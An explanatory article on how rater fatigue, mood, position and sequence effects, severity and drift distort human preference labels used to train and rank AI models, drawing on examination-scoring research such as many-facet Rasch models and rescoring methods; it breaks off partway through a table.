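# Rater fatigue, mood, order effects and drift in AI preference data

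## What a preference label records and how a rater can distort it

Preference data are records of people, called raters, choosing between answers that an AI system has written. Chatbot developers use them to train models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and to rank finished models. The raters may be contractors working through a batch for a data vendor or members of the public trying out a chatbot. Developers treat each choice as evidence about the answers, but it also depends on the rater and on circumstances such as how long the rater has been working, what they read a minute earlier and which answer came first on the screen. Researchers in educational testing have studied such influences on examiners for more than a century and call them rater effects.

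### From the screen to the trained model

A rater reads a prompt, such as a request for help with a letter to a landlord, and two answers, then picks one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes interfaces that ask only for a winner, others that allow a tie, and others that ask how strong the preference is on a five-point or eight-point scale. An early Anthropic project used eight points, which leaves no midpoint for a tie, but kept only the winner for training.

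A preference label records which of two answers to a prompt the rater chose. It is a relative judgement, made by comparing the answers with each other. An absolute judgement, such as a score out of ten or "both are bad", compares an answer with a standard in the rater's mind. The chosen answer need not be good, and Lambert points out that a model can still learn from the choice when every answer on offer is wrong.

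Developers then use many such labels to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the quality scores of the two answers, measured in logits (the natural logarithm of the odds). If the scores are equal, the rater has a 50% chance of picking each answer. A gap of 1 logit gives the rater a 73% chance of choosing the better answer, and a gap of 2 logits gives an 88% chance. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change these chances.

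Training adjusts the scores to predict the labels. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the rater's choice. If the chosen answer is already 1 logit ahead, the penalty is 0.31. If it is 1 logit behind, the penalty is 1.31, and training corrects the gap between the two scores about 2.7 times as strongly. A surprising label therefore changes the scores more than an expected one, whether the rater noticed something real or clicked on the wrong side.

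After that, the reward model's scores replace the raters' judgments. The developer adjusts the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *Lecture 8*, from the slides that accompany Lambert's book, lists what that single score has to reflect: helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, but also the rater's psychology and culture and the interface.

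A small bias in the labels can grow during training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through an example in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Suppose a fifth of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of answer. Overall, raters then pick that kind of answer 53% of the time instead of 50%, and a reward model that fits the labels exactly gives it an advantage of 0.12 logits. The final training step multiplies its odds against the rival answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for straying from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, for example, the odds more than triple. These inputs are illustrative, and the paper presents a hypothesis without measuring a real training set.

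### The main rater effects

The table uses the vocabulary of examination research where it fits and adds the terms that a choice between two answers requires.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A tendency to give lower scores than other raters to the same work | A rater gives a correct but plain recipe 4 out of 10 where colleagues give it 7. |
| Consistency | How strongly a rater's choices follow real differences in quality; low consistency pushes choices towards a coin flip | A rater who skims picks the answer with the wrong tax rule almost as often as the one with the right rule. |
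| Position effect | A lean towards the answer that comes first, or sits on one side, within a pair | Torn between two travel plans, a rater keeps choosing the one on the left. |
| Sequence effect | The influence of earlier items, or of an item's place in the session, on the current judgement | After five pairs of excellent poems, a rater marks a decent pair "both are bad". |
| Rater drift | A change over time in severity, consistency or use of the scale | A rater who forgave invented references in the first week penalises all of them in the fourth. |
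| Rater state | The rater's temporary condition while judging, such as fatigue, mood or stress | After an hour of prompts about self-harm, a shaken rater favours whichever answer offers comfort first. |

Severity has had most of the attention. Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, call it arguably the most pervasive and harmful effect in examinations where people score performances. It is easy to confuse with low consistency, since both make raters disagree. In 1890 the economist Edgeworth, in *Problems in Probabilities*, separated the two by comparing the marks two examiners gave the same 400 English compositions. The mean mark was 227, and one examiner marked about 20 higher than the other on average. The typical gap between their marks for a single essay was 67, and removing the constant 20 reduced it only to 64. So the examiners differed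 a little in severity and a great deal about particular essays. Edgeworth also noted that a constant difference leaves the candidates in the same order. The Bradley–Terry formula has a similar property, because it uses only the difference between two answers' scores, which an equal deduction from both leaves unchanged.

Drift can affect any of these habits. Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, studied the scoring of a 2002 American examination in English literature. Some raters' accuracy changed as the scoring went on, while others began to use the scale's categories differently. Drift is a pattern in the recorded labels, and the rater's state is one possible cause. New guidelines can cause drift even when a rater is well rested, and fatigue or a bad mood on one afternoon can distort fifty labels without producing a trend.

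"Order effect" is ambiguous because people use it both for an answer's position within a pair and for a pair's place in a session. Some raters tend to favour the answer on the left. A developer can put each model's answers on the left half of the time so that this tendency favours no model overall, although it still affects individual labels. Balancing positions doesn't address fatigue, because a rater who is tired by the 200th pair of the day is tired whichever answer is on the left. Neighbouring items can also influence a judgment, and this effect is separate from place in the session. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) reports an experiment in which student teachers gave average essays lower marks after five good essays than after five poor ones. Such contrast can occur in the first ten minutes of a session, before raters tire.

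### Values, state and slips

Two raters may choose differently, or one rater may choose differently on two days, for at least three kinds of reason: a lasting difference in values, a temporary state, or a mistake. Suppose a user asks whether to confront a friend about drinking. One rater prefers the blunt answer because she thinks people deserve candour, and she would choose it again next month. Another usually prefers candour too, but picks the gentler answer at the end of a miserable shift. A third misreads a sentence, or means to click left and clicks right.

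A common way of sorting disagreement uses only two classes, noise and signal. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and plain errors as noise, which developers should reduce, and disagreement from personal beliefs and experience as signal, which they should keep. Rater state fits badly into either class. A bad mood is not a belief that developers should preserve, but its effects may not be random. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) offers a more useful division for rater state, between systematic variation, which a model can learn, and random variation, which it cannot.

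The distinction matters because collecting more labels makes up for slips that fall equally on both sides, which blur the result but favour no kind of answer. State effects behave in much the same way if each rater's good and bad hours are independent of everyone else's and push in no particular direction. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that raters who work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same distressing material may shift in the same direction. Averaging does not remove a shared shift, and checking whether raters agree does not reveal it, since people can agree on a mistake. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, argue more generally that agreement between labels is some evidence that a measurement is repeatable but does not prove that it captures what it should.

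A single label barely helps to tell the three sources apart. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements to see which parts of the prompt and answers they read, as a possible way to separate differing opinions from low confidence and careless work. Reading less of an answer was not associated with more disagreement in this study, so even this extra information is not a simple test for slips.

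Patterns over many labels are more promising. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports on raters who sorted political texts in Setswana, a southern African language, by sentiment. In every batch, the raters confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels. In batches five to seven, agreement fell because confusion rose across all pairs at once. The researchers attributed the stable confusion to real ambiguity caused by indirect political language, and the later, general rise to a decline in the work, including labelling without much thought. That seems the more likely explanation, though the pattern alone does not show whether the raters were tired, bored or hurried.

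A change in a rater's scores over time may also be a real change of mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined cases in which the same rater had scored an identical exchange more than once. One rater scored a stock reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which is hard to explain by any settled view. Another rater was shown a neutral reply to the question of whether Kanye is a good role model, and scored it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Calling the second score an error would assume that the first was right, but both are defensible because the reply was balanced and also evasive. The rater may have given more weight to its balance one time and to its evasiveness the other.

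Raters' judgements also change because they learn. Someone who discovers that a confident answer about medicines was false should judge the next one differently, and someone who has seen a month of better answers may reasonably expect more. Developers sometimes want this change. In the vendor contracts Lambert describes, labels arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the first weeks serve partly for calibration. Meadows and Billington explain that candidates who take the same test twice remember their answers after a short gap and have learned something after a long one. The same applies to raters, so differences between judgements made far apart mix error with real change. To separate the two, a developer needs some outside fact, such as a verified answer or the date the guidelines changed.

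A rater can be consistent and still misunderstand the criterion. If the developer meant "helpful" as "useful to this person" but a rater always takes it to mean "informative", the rater will give the same labels month after month. Ghafouri and colleagues note that no test of consistency can detect this misunderstanding.

### Why examination boards met the problem first

Examination boards had to divide thousands of essays among many markers long before anyone trained chatbots. Essays have no answer key, and a candidate's university place could depend on the mark. Edgeworth reported that when 28 highly competent examiners marked the same piece of Latin prose, two of them typically differed by about 20% of the average mark. A colleague, Mrs Bryant, re-marked forty geometry papers after some weeks and differed from her first marks by 12%, even after a correction for a change of scale. Meadows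 and Billington observe that if an examiner's severity changes over time, a candidate's mark depends on when the examiner reached the script.

*Which is better one experienced marker or many inexperienced markers*, from Cambridge Assessment, describes how exam boards check markers with "seed scripts", which senior examiners mark in advance and the board slips into each marker's allocation at random intervals. Markers don't know which scripts these are, so a growing gap between their marks and the agreed ones is a warning of drift. AI preference data seldom allow a comparable check. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the same person rarely judges the same answer twice in the most widely used datasets. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters, and usually lack records of breaks, workload and what the rater saw earlier. As of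 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developer has released all its human preference data along with the methods used to collect them.

Evidence on rater effects comes from several sources, each with limits. Examination records follow many raters for days or years and can show how much their severity changes, but they mostly cover work scored on its own rather than in pairs. Slow changes are hard to detect even in these records. In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, 2001), the chance of detecting a practice or fatigue pattern exceeded 50% only when the effect was very large. Theory can show which distortions should cancel when one rater compares two answers, but not how large they are in practice. This includes the many-facet Rasch model, which splits a score into the quality of the work, the difficulty of the criterion and the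 severity of the rater. An experiment that randomly swaps the two answers or varies session length can identify a cause, though usually in a smaller and more controlled setting than paid rating work. Giving a rater the same pair twice measures instability, but doesn't show whether a slip, a mood or a new opinion caused it. Self-reports are often the only source on mood and stress, but a rater who reports exhaustion may still be judging well. Time-stamped logs cover real work on a large scale, where the raters, prompts and models can all change in the same week, so a trend in the labels has several possible causes.

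## What examination scoring records show about severity and drift

Examination boards usually know which rater scored each script, and many have two raters score the same script. Statisticians can use that overlap to estimate each rater's severity, correct candidates' marks for it and check whether it changes. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. A "facet" is anything that raises or lowers a score, such as the essay, the marking criterion or the rater.

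### The many-facet Rasch model

Suppose a rater is hesitating between a 3 and a 4 for the grammar of an essay. The model gives the log-odds of the higher score as

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = q - d - s - t_k$$

Here P_k is the probability of score category k, and P_{k−1} is the probability of the category just below it. The four terms on the right are all in logits:

- q is the quality of the work.
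- d is the difficulty of the criterion. It is positive if raters in general give lower scores for grammar than for the other criteria.
- s is the severity of the rater. A harsh rater lowers the odds in exactly the same way as a harder criterion.
- t_k is the category threshold, or how hard it is to reach category k from the one below. The top category usually has a high threshold because raters seldom award it.

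If work has a quality of +1 logit and the criterion difficulty and threshold are both zero, a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 has log-odds of 1.5 and gives the higher of the two categories 82% of the time. A harsh rater with a severity of +0.5 has log-odds of 0.5 and gives it 62% of the time. Severity matters most for work near the threshold. At a quality of +4 logits, which is far above it, the same two raters give the higher category 99% and 97% of the time.

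A computer program finds the values that best predict all the scores together. It can distinguish a harsh rater from a weak batch of essays only if raters score some of the same essays. If rater A gives lower scores than rater B to the essays they share, and B gives lower scores than rater C to the essays those two share, the program can place all three on one scale of severity.

The scores show only how raters differ from each other, so analysts normally set the average severity to zero. A "severe" rater is therefore one who is more severe than colleagues. If every rater becomes harsher in the same week, the average severity is still zero by definition, and the model's estimates of the quality of the work fall instead. To detect a shared shift, the board needs something that stays fixed, such as a set of old scripts.

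The basic model also makes strong assumptions. It gives each rater one severity, which applies equally to every script and never changes. It also treats all raters as equally consistent, as Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) point out in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*.

### How much raters differ, and how boards can adjust for it

Trained professionals can differ a great deal in severity. *Examining Rater Effects in TestDaF Writing and Speaking Performance Assessments* (Eckes, 2005) analysed the April 2002 sitting of TestDaF, a German-language test for foreign applicants to German universities. Twenty-nine raters scored the essays of 1,359 candidates, with two raters for each essay. All were experienced teachers of German whom the test's organisers had selected, trained and monitored, yet their severities spanned 4.26 logits, about a third of the range of the candidates'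 proficiency. If an average rater would put an essay in the higher of two neighbouring categories half the time, the harshest rater would do so about 10% of the time and the most lenient about 89%. The severities of the 31 raters who scored the speaking test spanned 2.85 logits.

Eckes did not consider these differences unusual. He cites a meta-analysis of 79 studies, covering many kinds of ratings, in which raters accounted for an average of 37% of the variation in scores. That figure combines raters' general severity with their reactions to particular people.

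Once the program has estimated how severe each rater is, it can calculate the score that each candidate would have received from a rater of average severity, which Eckes calls the fair score. TestDaF raters award levels up to 5, and a candidate needs an average of at least 4.5 to receive a 5.

Candidate 813 had the harshest rater in the group (+2.17 logits) and another who was slightly harsher than average (+0.26). Their scores averaged 4.33, which is level 4. The program estimated the essay's quality at 4.35 logits. With the test's average thresholds, the equation predicts a score of about 4.1 from the first rater and 4.6 from the second, consistent with the 4.33 average. It predicts about 4.65 from an average rater, which would have been level 5. Candidate 504 benefited from two very lenient raters (−1.67 and −2.08), whose scores averaged 4.50, which is level 5. The fair score was 4.03,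 which is level 4.

Across the whole writing test, fair scores would have changed the level of 183 candidates (13.5%), moving 140 down and 43 up. In the speaking test, they would have changed the level of 17.1% of candidates, mostly upward. The effect was larger in the 1999 Advanced Placement (AP) examination in English literature, which American high-school students take for university credit. *Monitoring Faculty Consultant Performance in the Advanced Placement English Literature and Composition* (Engelhard and Myford, 2003) found that adjusting for severity would have changed the grades of about 30% of students, almost all by one grade or less. The share was probably larger partly because each AP essay had only one rater, so no second rater could offset a harsh score. The two examinations also had different grade boundaries, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

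An adjustment removes an estimated bias, but it leaves the candidate's result uncertain. Candidate 813's quality estimate rests on six scores (two raters, three criteria) and has a standard error of 0.83 logits. It is only about 0.6 logits above the point where an average rater's scores would average 4.5, so the case for raising this candidate to level 5 is fairly weak. The case for lowering candidate 504 is stronger, because that estimate is about 1.8 logits below the same point, with a similar standard error. Fair scores are also defined relative to the average rater, so if the whole group is too lenient about weak arguments, the fair scores will be too lenient as well.

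### Fit statistics

Adjusting for a rater's severity makes sense only if the rater's scoring roughly fits the model. A rater who is harsh on Monday's essays and generous on Tuesday's may have an average severity of zero, but treating this person as an average rater would be a mistake. Fit statistics are the usual way to check for this kind of mismatch.

For each score a rater gives, the program uses the model to calculate an expected score and a standard deviation. It subtracts the expected score from the actual one, divides by the standard deviation and squares the result. For the harshest TestDaF rater scoring candidate 813's essay, the expected score is 4.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. If the rater gives a 4, the squared result is 0.03. If the rater gives a 3, it is about 5. The average of these squares over all of a rater's scores is called the outfit, and it should be close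 to 1. The infit is a weighted average that gives less weight to scores that were almost certain under the model. One very unexpected score can therefore raise the outfit sharply, while the infit responds more to many moderately unexpected ones.

A value well above 1 means the rater's scores are more erratic than the model predicts. A value well below 1 means they are too predictable, which often happens when a rater gives nearly everyone a middling score or scores every criterion from one overall impression. Analysts commonly accept values between 0.5 and 1.5, though some prefer 0.7 to 1.3. In the TestDaF writing data, every rater was within the wider limits. About a quarter were too predictable by the narrower limits, but none was too erratic. In the speaking test, about a tenth of the raters had an outfit above 1.5.

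A rater's scores can fit the model well even if the rater is stricter on some criteria than on others. Eckes also tested whether raters were equally severe on each of the three writing criteria. In 38% of the combinations of rater and criterion, the scores differed significantly from what the rater's overall severity predicted. A rater might, for instance, be strict about grammar but lenient about whether the candidate had answered the question. Only 3.6% of the combinations of rater and candidate showed a significant difference. The ordinary fit statistics showed little sign that severity varied so much by criterion.

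### How long a severity estimate stays useful

Eckes quotes the language-testing researcher Tim McNamara, who recommended that boards train raters to be consistent and then correct for the remaining differences in severity. This advice is sensible as long as those differences stay stable. A board that uses severity measured in January to correct scores in June assumes that its raters have not changed much.

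Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, tested whether corrections for rater severity remain useful over time. They studied four components of the clinical skills examination then part of US medical licensing. Corrections based on severity at one point lost much of their value over the following months, and in some cases they eventually made scores less accurate than leaving them uncorrected.

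For example, suppose a rater had a severity of +0.5 logits in January, and the board adds 0.5 logits to the scores of all this rater's candidates. If the rater's severity has fallen to −0.5 by June, those candidates benefit from both the leniency and the credit, and their scores are a full logit too high instead of half a logit. If severities vary as much in June as they did in January, subtracting the January estimates reduces error only when the correlation between the two sets is above 0.5, and adds error when it is below. A cautious board could subtract only part of each estimate. With a correlation of 0.4, subtracting 40% would still help a little.

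A rater's past severity is also a poor predictor of later severity over longer periods. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers a large group of raters who scored the writing paper of a national English examination between 2002 and 2014. Neither the severity nor the consistency of individual raters was stable, so it was difficult, although not impossible, to predict one year's values from the previous year's.

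Raters can also change within a single round of scoring. *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) estimated raters' severity in five successive periods as they scored an essay from California's Golden State Examination. The raters drifted towards the group's average. However, their team leaders were receiving feedback on severity during the scoring and passing it on, so raters who work alone may not converge in the same way. Some apparent convergence can also come from measurement error. A rater who looks extremely harsh in the first period is probably harsh, but chance has probably exaggerated the estimate, so the rater will tend to look closer to average in the second period even without changing.

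Drift across a whole testing programme can be much smaller than these results suggest. Measurement Inc., a commercial test-scoring company, describes its own research in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable from one administration to the next. In English, raters became slightly more severe on short answers, while on essays they became more severe on some traits and more lenient on others. The researchers estimated that the combined drift changed students' final scores by less than one point, on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points.

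Overall results can stay stable even when individual raters' severity changes. If some raters become harsher while others become more lenient, the changes largely cancel across thousands of candidates, though they still matter to a candidate whose one or two raters moved in the same direction. Final scores on such tests may also include multiple-choice questions, which raters can't affect. Similarly, these changes probably matter less to a developer comparing the average quality of two models' answers than to one who relies on each individual label.

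### Kinds of drift and how to detect them

So far, "drift" has mostly meant a change in severity. In 2001, Wolfe and colleagues defined a broader set of changes, which they called differential rater functioning over time. The table lists the three pairs of effects in this set and the signs each should produce in a Rasch analysis.

| Kind of drift | What changes | What an analyst looks for |
|---|---|---|
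| Primacy and recency | The rater is harsher or more lenient early in the scoring than later on. | Different severity estimates for the same rater in different periods |
| Differential centrality and extremism | The rater retreats to the middle of the scale, or starts to use its ends more often. | Scores that become less or more spread out than the model expects |
| Practice and fatigue | The rater's scores follow the quality of the work more closely with experience, or less closely with tiredness. | Scores that become less or more erratic, which shows in the fit statistics |

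Wolfe and colleagues then simulated raters with each kind of drift. Their methods were useful for detecting changes in severity and in the use of extreme categories, particularly when the effects were moderate or large. Practice and fatigue were much harder to detect. The false-alarm rate stayed close to its intended level throughout, so the methods' weakness was that they missed real drift.

One reason is probably that practice and fatigue may not change the average score. If a tired rater makes as many generous mistakes as harsh ones, severity stays the same and only the scatter of the scores increases. Measuring scatter takes a lot of data. With 50 scores in each of two periods, chance alone typically moves the fit statistic by about 0.2 in each period, so a rise from 1.0 to 1.3 would not stand out. If an analysis of examination records finds no tired raters, there may have been none,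 or the test may have been too weak to detect them. Experiments that control how long people work avoid some of this difficulty.

The scores also cannot show whether practice or fatigue caused a change in a rater's consistency, since a batch of unusually difficult scripts could make a rater just as erratic. If practice and fatigue occur together, each can hide the other's effect.

Myford and Wolfe found such changes in real scoring from the 2002 AP English examination. The changes were statistically significant, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but they may have been too small to affect students' grades.

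### Models in which raters change

The simplest way to include drift in the Rasch model is to add a term for the period, which raises or lowers all raters' severity together. This term can capture a shared shift if the board has some way of knowing that the scripts did not get better or worse. But it can't show that one rater became harsher while another became more lenient.

To find changes in individual raters, the analyst replaces each rater's single severity s with a separate one for each period. With 29 raters and five days of scoring, this means estimating 145 severities instead of 29. The model allows severity to change in any way from day to day but treats it as constant within each day. The daily estimates are less precise because each uses only part of a rater's scores. In the TestDaF writing test, a rater's severity had an average standard error of 0.14 logits. If the scoring had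 taken five equal days, the standard error for each day would have been about 0.31. A rater's severity would have had to change by almost 0.9 logits between two days to be significant by the usual test. That is nearly as large as the gap between the two raters in the first example, who gave the higher category 82% and 62% of the time.

A third version links the days. It assumes that a rater's severity today is probably close to what it was yesterday:

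$$s_{\text{today}} \sim \text{Normal}(s_{\text{yesterday}},\ \sigma)$$

Statisticians call this a Markov model, because today's value depends on the past only through yesterday's. The standard deviation σ measures how much a rater's severity tends to change from day to day, and the program estimates it separately for each rater. Suppose a rater's severity was 0.2 yesterday, and today's scores alone give an estimate of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.3. If the rater is normally steady, with a σ of 0.1, the model estimates today's severity at about 0.26 and attributes most of the jump to chance. If the rater often changes, with a σ of 0.5, the estimate is 0.64.

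This link helps most when each rater has few scores per day and matters less as the scores accumulate. It also gives the board a single number, σ, for identifying unstable raters. But if the board issues new instructions on Wednesday morning and the raters immediately become stricter, a model built for gradual change will tend to underestimate the jump and may spread it over the surrounding days. An analyst who knows when the instructions changed can allow for a break at that point.

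All of these models deal with severity. The dynamic model of Mignemi and colleagues also allows for changes in consistency and for the influence of the previous item. Without some of its finer terms, it looks like this for the nth item that a rater judges:

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = c_n\,(q_n - s - b_n - t_k)$$

The multiplier c_n is the rater's discrimination, which corresponds to what the previous section called consistency. It can change smoothly over the session, perhaps rising as the rater warms up and falling as they tire. The term s is the rater's severity on the criterion. The term b_n is extra severity on the current item, and it varies around ρ times the quality of the previous item. If ρ is 0.2 and the previous essay was excellent, at +2 logits, the rater is on average 0.4 logits harsher on the next one. A borderline essay's chance of the higher category then falls from 50% to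 40%. If ρ is negative, a good essay makes the rater more lenient on the next one.

Mignemi and colleagues applied the model to data from 100 people, who each smelled ten of 58 odours at home and rated them on several scales. Average discrimination rose from 0.86 for the first odour to about 1.10 around the eighth or ninth, then fell to about 1.05 for the tenth. If nothing else affected discrimination, a rater facing an odour 1 logit above a threshold would choose the higher category 70% of the time at the start and 75% at the peak. The rise is fairly convincing, because the range of plausible values for the first odour does not overlap with those for the seventh and eighth. The dip at the end is too small to count as evidence of fatigue, and a session of ten odours is short.

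The evidence that earlier odours influenced later ratings is weaker. Some raters had large estimates of ρ, but their uncertainty ranges were wide enough to include zero. Adding the two order effects to the model improved its expected predictions by only 13.8 points on a standard measure called WAIC. A technical change in how the model described the distribution of the odours' quality made a difference of about 10 points. Terms that let an odour score differently from one scale to another and let raters react differently to particular odours mattered far more in these data, improving the model by about 1,500 points.

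The dynamic model's discrimination curve is an average over all raters, so it can't show which rater is getting tired. And because s stays constant, the model has no term for a rater who slowly becomes more lenient over several weeks. An analyst who suspects both kinds of change would need to combine this model with the day-by-day severities described above.

### Benchmark essays and rescored scripts

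If all the raters and candidates are new each year, even an elaborate model can't separate a shift toward leniency shared by all the raters from an improvement in the candidates. Boards therefore ask raters to score some work that was also scored in an earlier year, since its quality can't have changed.

Examination boards can check for drift by mixing work with agreed scores into the live scoring, as they do with seed scripts. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) did this in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*. A panel of very experienced raters first chose benchmark essays and agreed on a score for each. The researchers gave copies to the ordinary raters during the scoring and recorded when each rater started and finished every packet of essays. Since each live essay had only one rater, the benchmarks also provided the link needed to compare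 raters. Because the agreed scores come from outside the group, comparing raters' scores with them can reveal a shared shift that would be missed by comparing ordinary raters' scores on the same essays.

Another way is to have this year's raters rescore a sample of last year's scripts, which testing organisations call trend scoring. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes a statewide reading and writing test in which the first year's scripts were scored again to remove the effect of the change in raters from the comparison between the two years. Without this step, a state might mistake more generous marking for an improvement in its schools.

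Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) show in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that new scores lower than the old ones are often not sound evidence that raters have become harsher, because of how boards choose the scripts to rescore. High scores may be rare, so a board that wants to check them will deliberately include more of them. Some boards take equal numbers from every score category. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a large American testing programme, uses a mixture of equal and proportional selection.

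Rescoring a sample with too many high-scoring essays can make raters seem harsher even when their standards haven't changed. Suppose raters score essays as pass or distinction, and 80% of essays get a pass. Raters are not perfectly consistent, so on a second reading 10% of the passes become distinctions and 40% of the distinctions become passes. Among 100 typical essays, 8 of the 80 passes go up and 8 of the 20 distinctions go down, so the overall result is unchanged and there is no drift. Now suppose the exam board rescores 50 passes and 50 distinctions. Five go up and 20 go down. The usual statistical test, a paired t-test, gives a value of about −3.1, and the board concludes with great confidence that its raters have become harsher. The scores actually fell because the sample contained too many distinctions, many of which were borderline essays that happened to get the higher score the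 first time.

The remedy is to compare essays that received the same original score. For example, 40% of the essays first given a distinction might have dropped to a pass when a second rater scored them in the first year. If 40% also drop when this year's raters score such essays, there is no sign of drift. If 60% drop, the raters have probably become harsher. The analyst repeats this for each original score and combines the results, ideally giving more weight to the scores that were more common in the first year. The method works only if the board had some scripts scored twice in the first year, so a programme has to plan for it before it knows whether drift will be a problem.

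Donoghue and Sgammato compared the two approaches in a simulation with 78,750 combinations of conditions, each repeated 1,000 times. The ordinary paired test kept false alarms under control when the rescored scripts had the same mix of scores as the originals. It produced far too many false alarms when the board took equal numbers from each category, and generally too many when it used a mixture. The like-for-like method had a false-alarm rate of about 2% however the board chose the scripts, and its best version detected 79% of the real changes on average. The researchers also tried statistics that use only the order of the scores, because the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 3 to 4. These performed almost as well but were no better at detecting changes.

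The same problem exists outside examinations. Donoghue and Sgammato note that it can arise when an organisation compares human scores with those of an automated scoring system, or an old version of such a system with a new one. It would also affect an AI developer who asked raters to rescore answers chosen for their unusually high scores. Some of those answers would score lower the second time even if the raters' standards had not changed.

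Rescoring detects changes in severity better than changes in consistency. Both approaches detected nearly all of the largest shifts in severity when they had enough scripts. When only the raters' discrimination changed, detection was poor in small samples.

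## What theory predicts for a choice between two answers

Examination boards have to estimate each rater's severity because every score depends on it. But in a forced choice between two answers, a rater who is equally harsh on both should still pick the better one. This is the main theoretical reason to expect drift to do less damage to preference labels than to examination scores. The same algebra shows which distortions still affect the choice and roughly how much they matter.

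### Why severity cancels

In the 1920s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to build a scale of quality from comparisons alone. He remarked that someone who looks at two samples of handwriting in a generous mood will think a little better of both. In 1978 Andrich, in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling*, put this remark into algebra by giving each rater a term for mood or severity. In the symbols used above for examination scores, the rater's impressions of answers A and B are

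$$\text{impression of A} = q_A - s + e_A \qquad \text{impression of B} = q_B - s + e_B$$

Here q is the quality of each answer, s is the rater's severity and e is a chance error. The rater chooses A if the impression of A is higher. Subtracting one impression from the other gives

$$q_A - q_B + e_A - e_B$$

A rater's severity cancels out when they compare two answers, and if the chance errors follow a suitable distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model. For example, two answers might have qualities of 1 and 0.2 logits. Without chance errors, a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 sees them as 1.5 and 0.7, and a harsh rater with a severity of +0.5 sees them as 0.5 and −0.3, so both see a gap of 0.8.

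When raters give scores, the analyst has to remove their severity statistically, as the many-facet Rasch model does. When a rater compares two answers, severity affects both and cancels out before the choice is recorded. Andrich describes this as eliminating severity "experimentally". The analyst doesn't need to estimate severity or assume anything about how it varies between raters.

British examination boards adopted paired comparisons in the 1990s partly for this reason (Bramley, 2007, *Paired Comparison Methods*). They wanted to know whether a grade from one board was worth as much as the same grade from another. Their earlier method asked examiners whether a script was above, at or below the standard for a grade, so the result depended on all the examiners having the same standard in mind. With pairs, examiners only had to say which script was better. Cambridge Assessment's *Summary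 of rank ordering and paired comparisons research* gives the example of a severe judge who would award two pieces of work a B and a lenient judge who might award both an A, yet agree with the severe judge about which is better.

Pollitt (2004), in *Let's stop marking exams*, proposed replacing marks with comparisons altogether. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, tried this with 23 teachers and examiners, who compared 564 geography essays. The resulting order had a reliability of 0.97. This is encouraging but doesn't test the theory directly, because nobody varied the raters' severity to see whether the order changed. Whitehouse and Pollitt list the cancelling of individual bias as an assumption of the method.

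Severity cancels out whether it differs between raters or changes within one rater from one pair to the next. Someone who is lenient in the morning and harsh by the evening can make the same choices all day, provided their severity stays constant while they read each pair. If they lose patience halfway through a pair and judge the second answer 0.2 logits more harshly, the first answer gains a 0.2-logit advantage.

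A rater's harshness cancels out of a choice between two answers only if the rater is equally harsh on everything. The harshest and most lenient writing raters in the TestDaF study were 4.26 logits apart, and a uniform difference of that size would not affect forced choices. But Eckes found that many of those raters were stricter on some criteria than on others. A rater who is unusually strict about grammar deducts more from the answer with more grammatical mistakes, so the extra strictness does not cancel out.

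Comparing two answers removes useful information along with the bias. A forced choice can't show whether either answer is acceptable. If all the raters became more lenient about invented references by the same amount, their choices between two answers that each contain one would not change.

### What does not cancel

A fuller equation for the chance of choosing answer A includes the influences that remain:

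$$P(A) = \sigma\big(c\,(q_A - q_B) + \ell + w\,(f_A - f_B)\big)$$

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns logits into a probability. The other new terms are these:

- c is the rater's consistency. It is 1 for a typical rater and 0 for one who ignores quality.
- ℓ is the lean towards A's position, in logits. It is positive if the rater favours the place where A appears and negative if the rater favours the other place.
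- w is the rater's taste for some feature of the answers, such as length or warmth, beyond what that feature contributes to quality.
- f is the amount of that feature in each answer.

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation of this form for AI judges, language models that compare other models' answers. The equation's features are the answer's length and whether it comes from the judge's own model family. Andrich had already distinguished tastes from mood, noting that a person's liking for a particular object affects every comparison that includes it.

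The table shows what each distortion does when one answer is better by 1 logit. The sizes are examples, not measurements.

| Distortion | Total in logits | Chance of choosing the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 73% |
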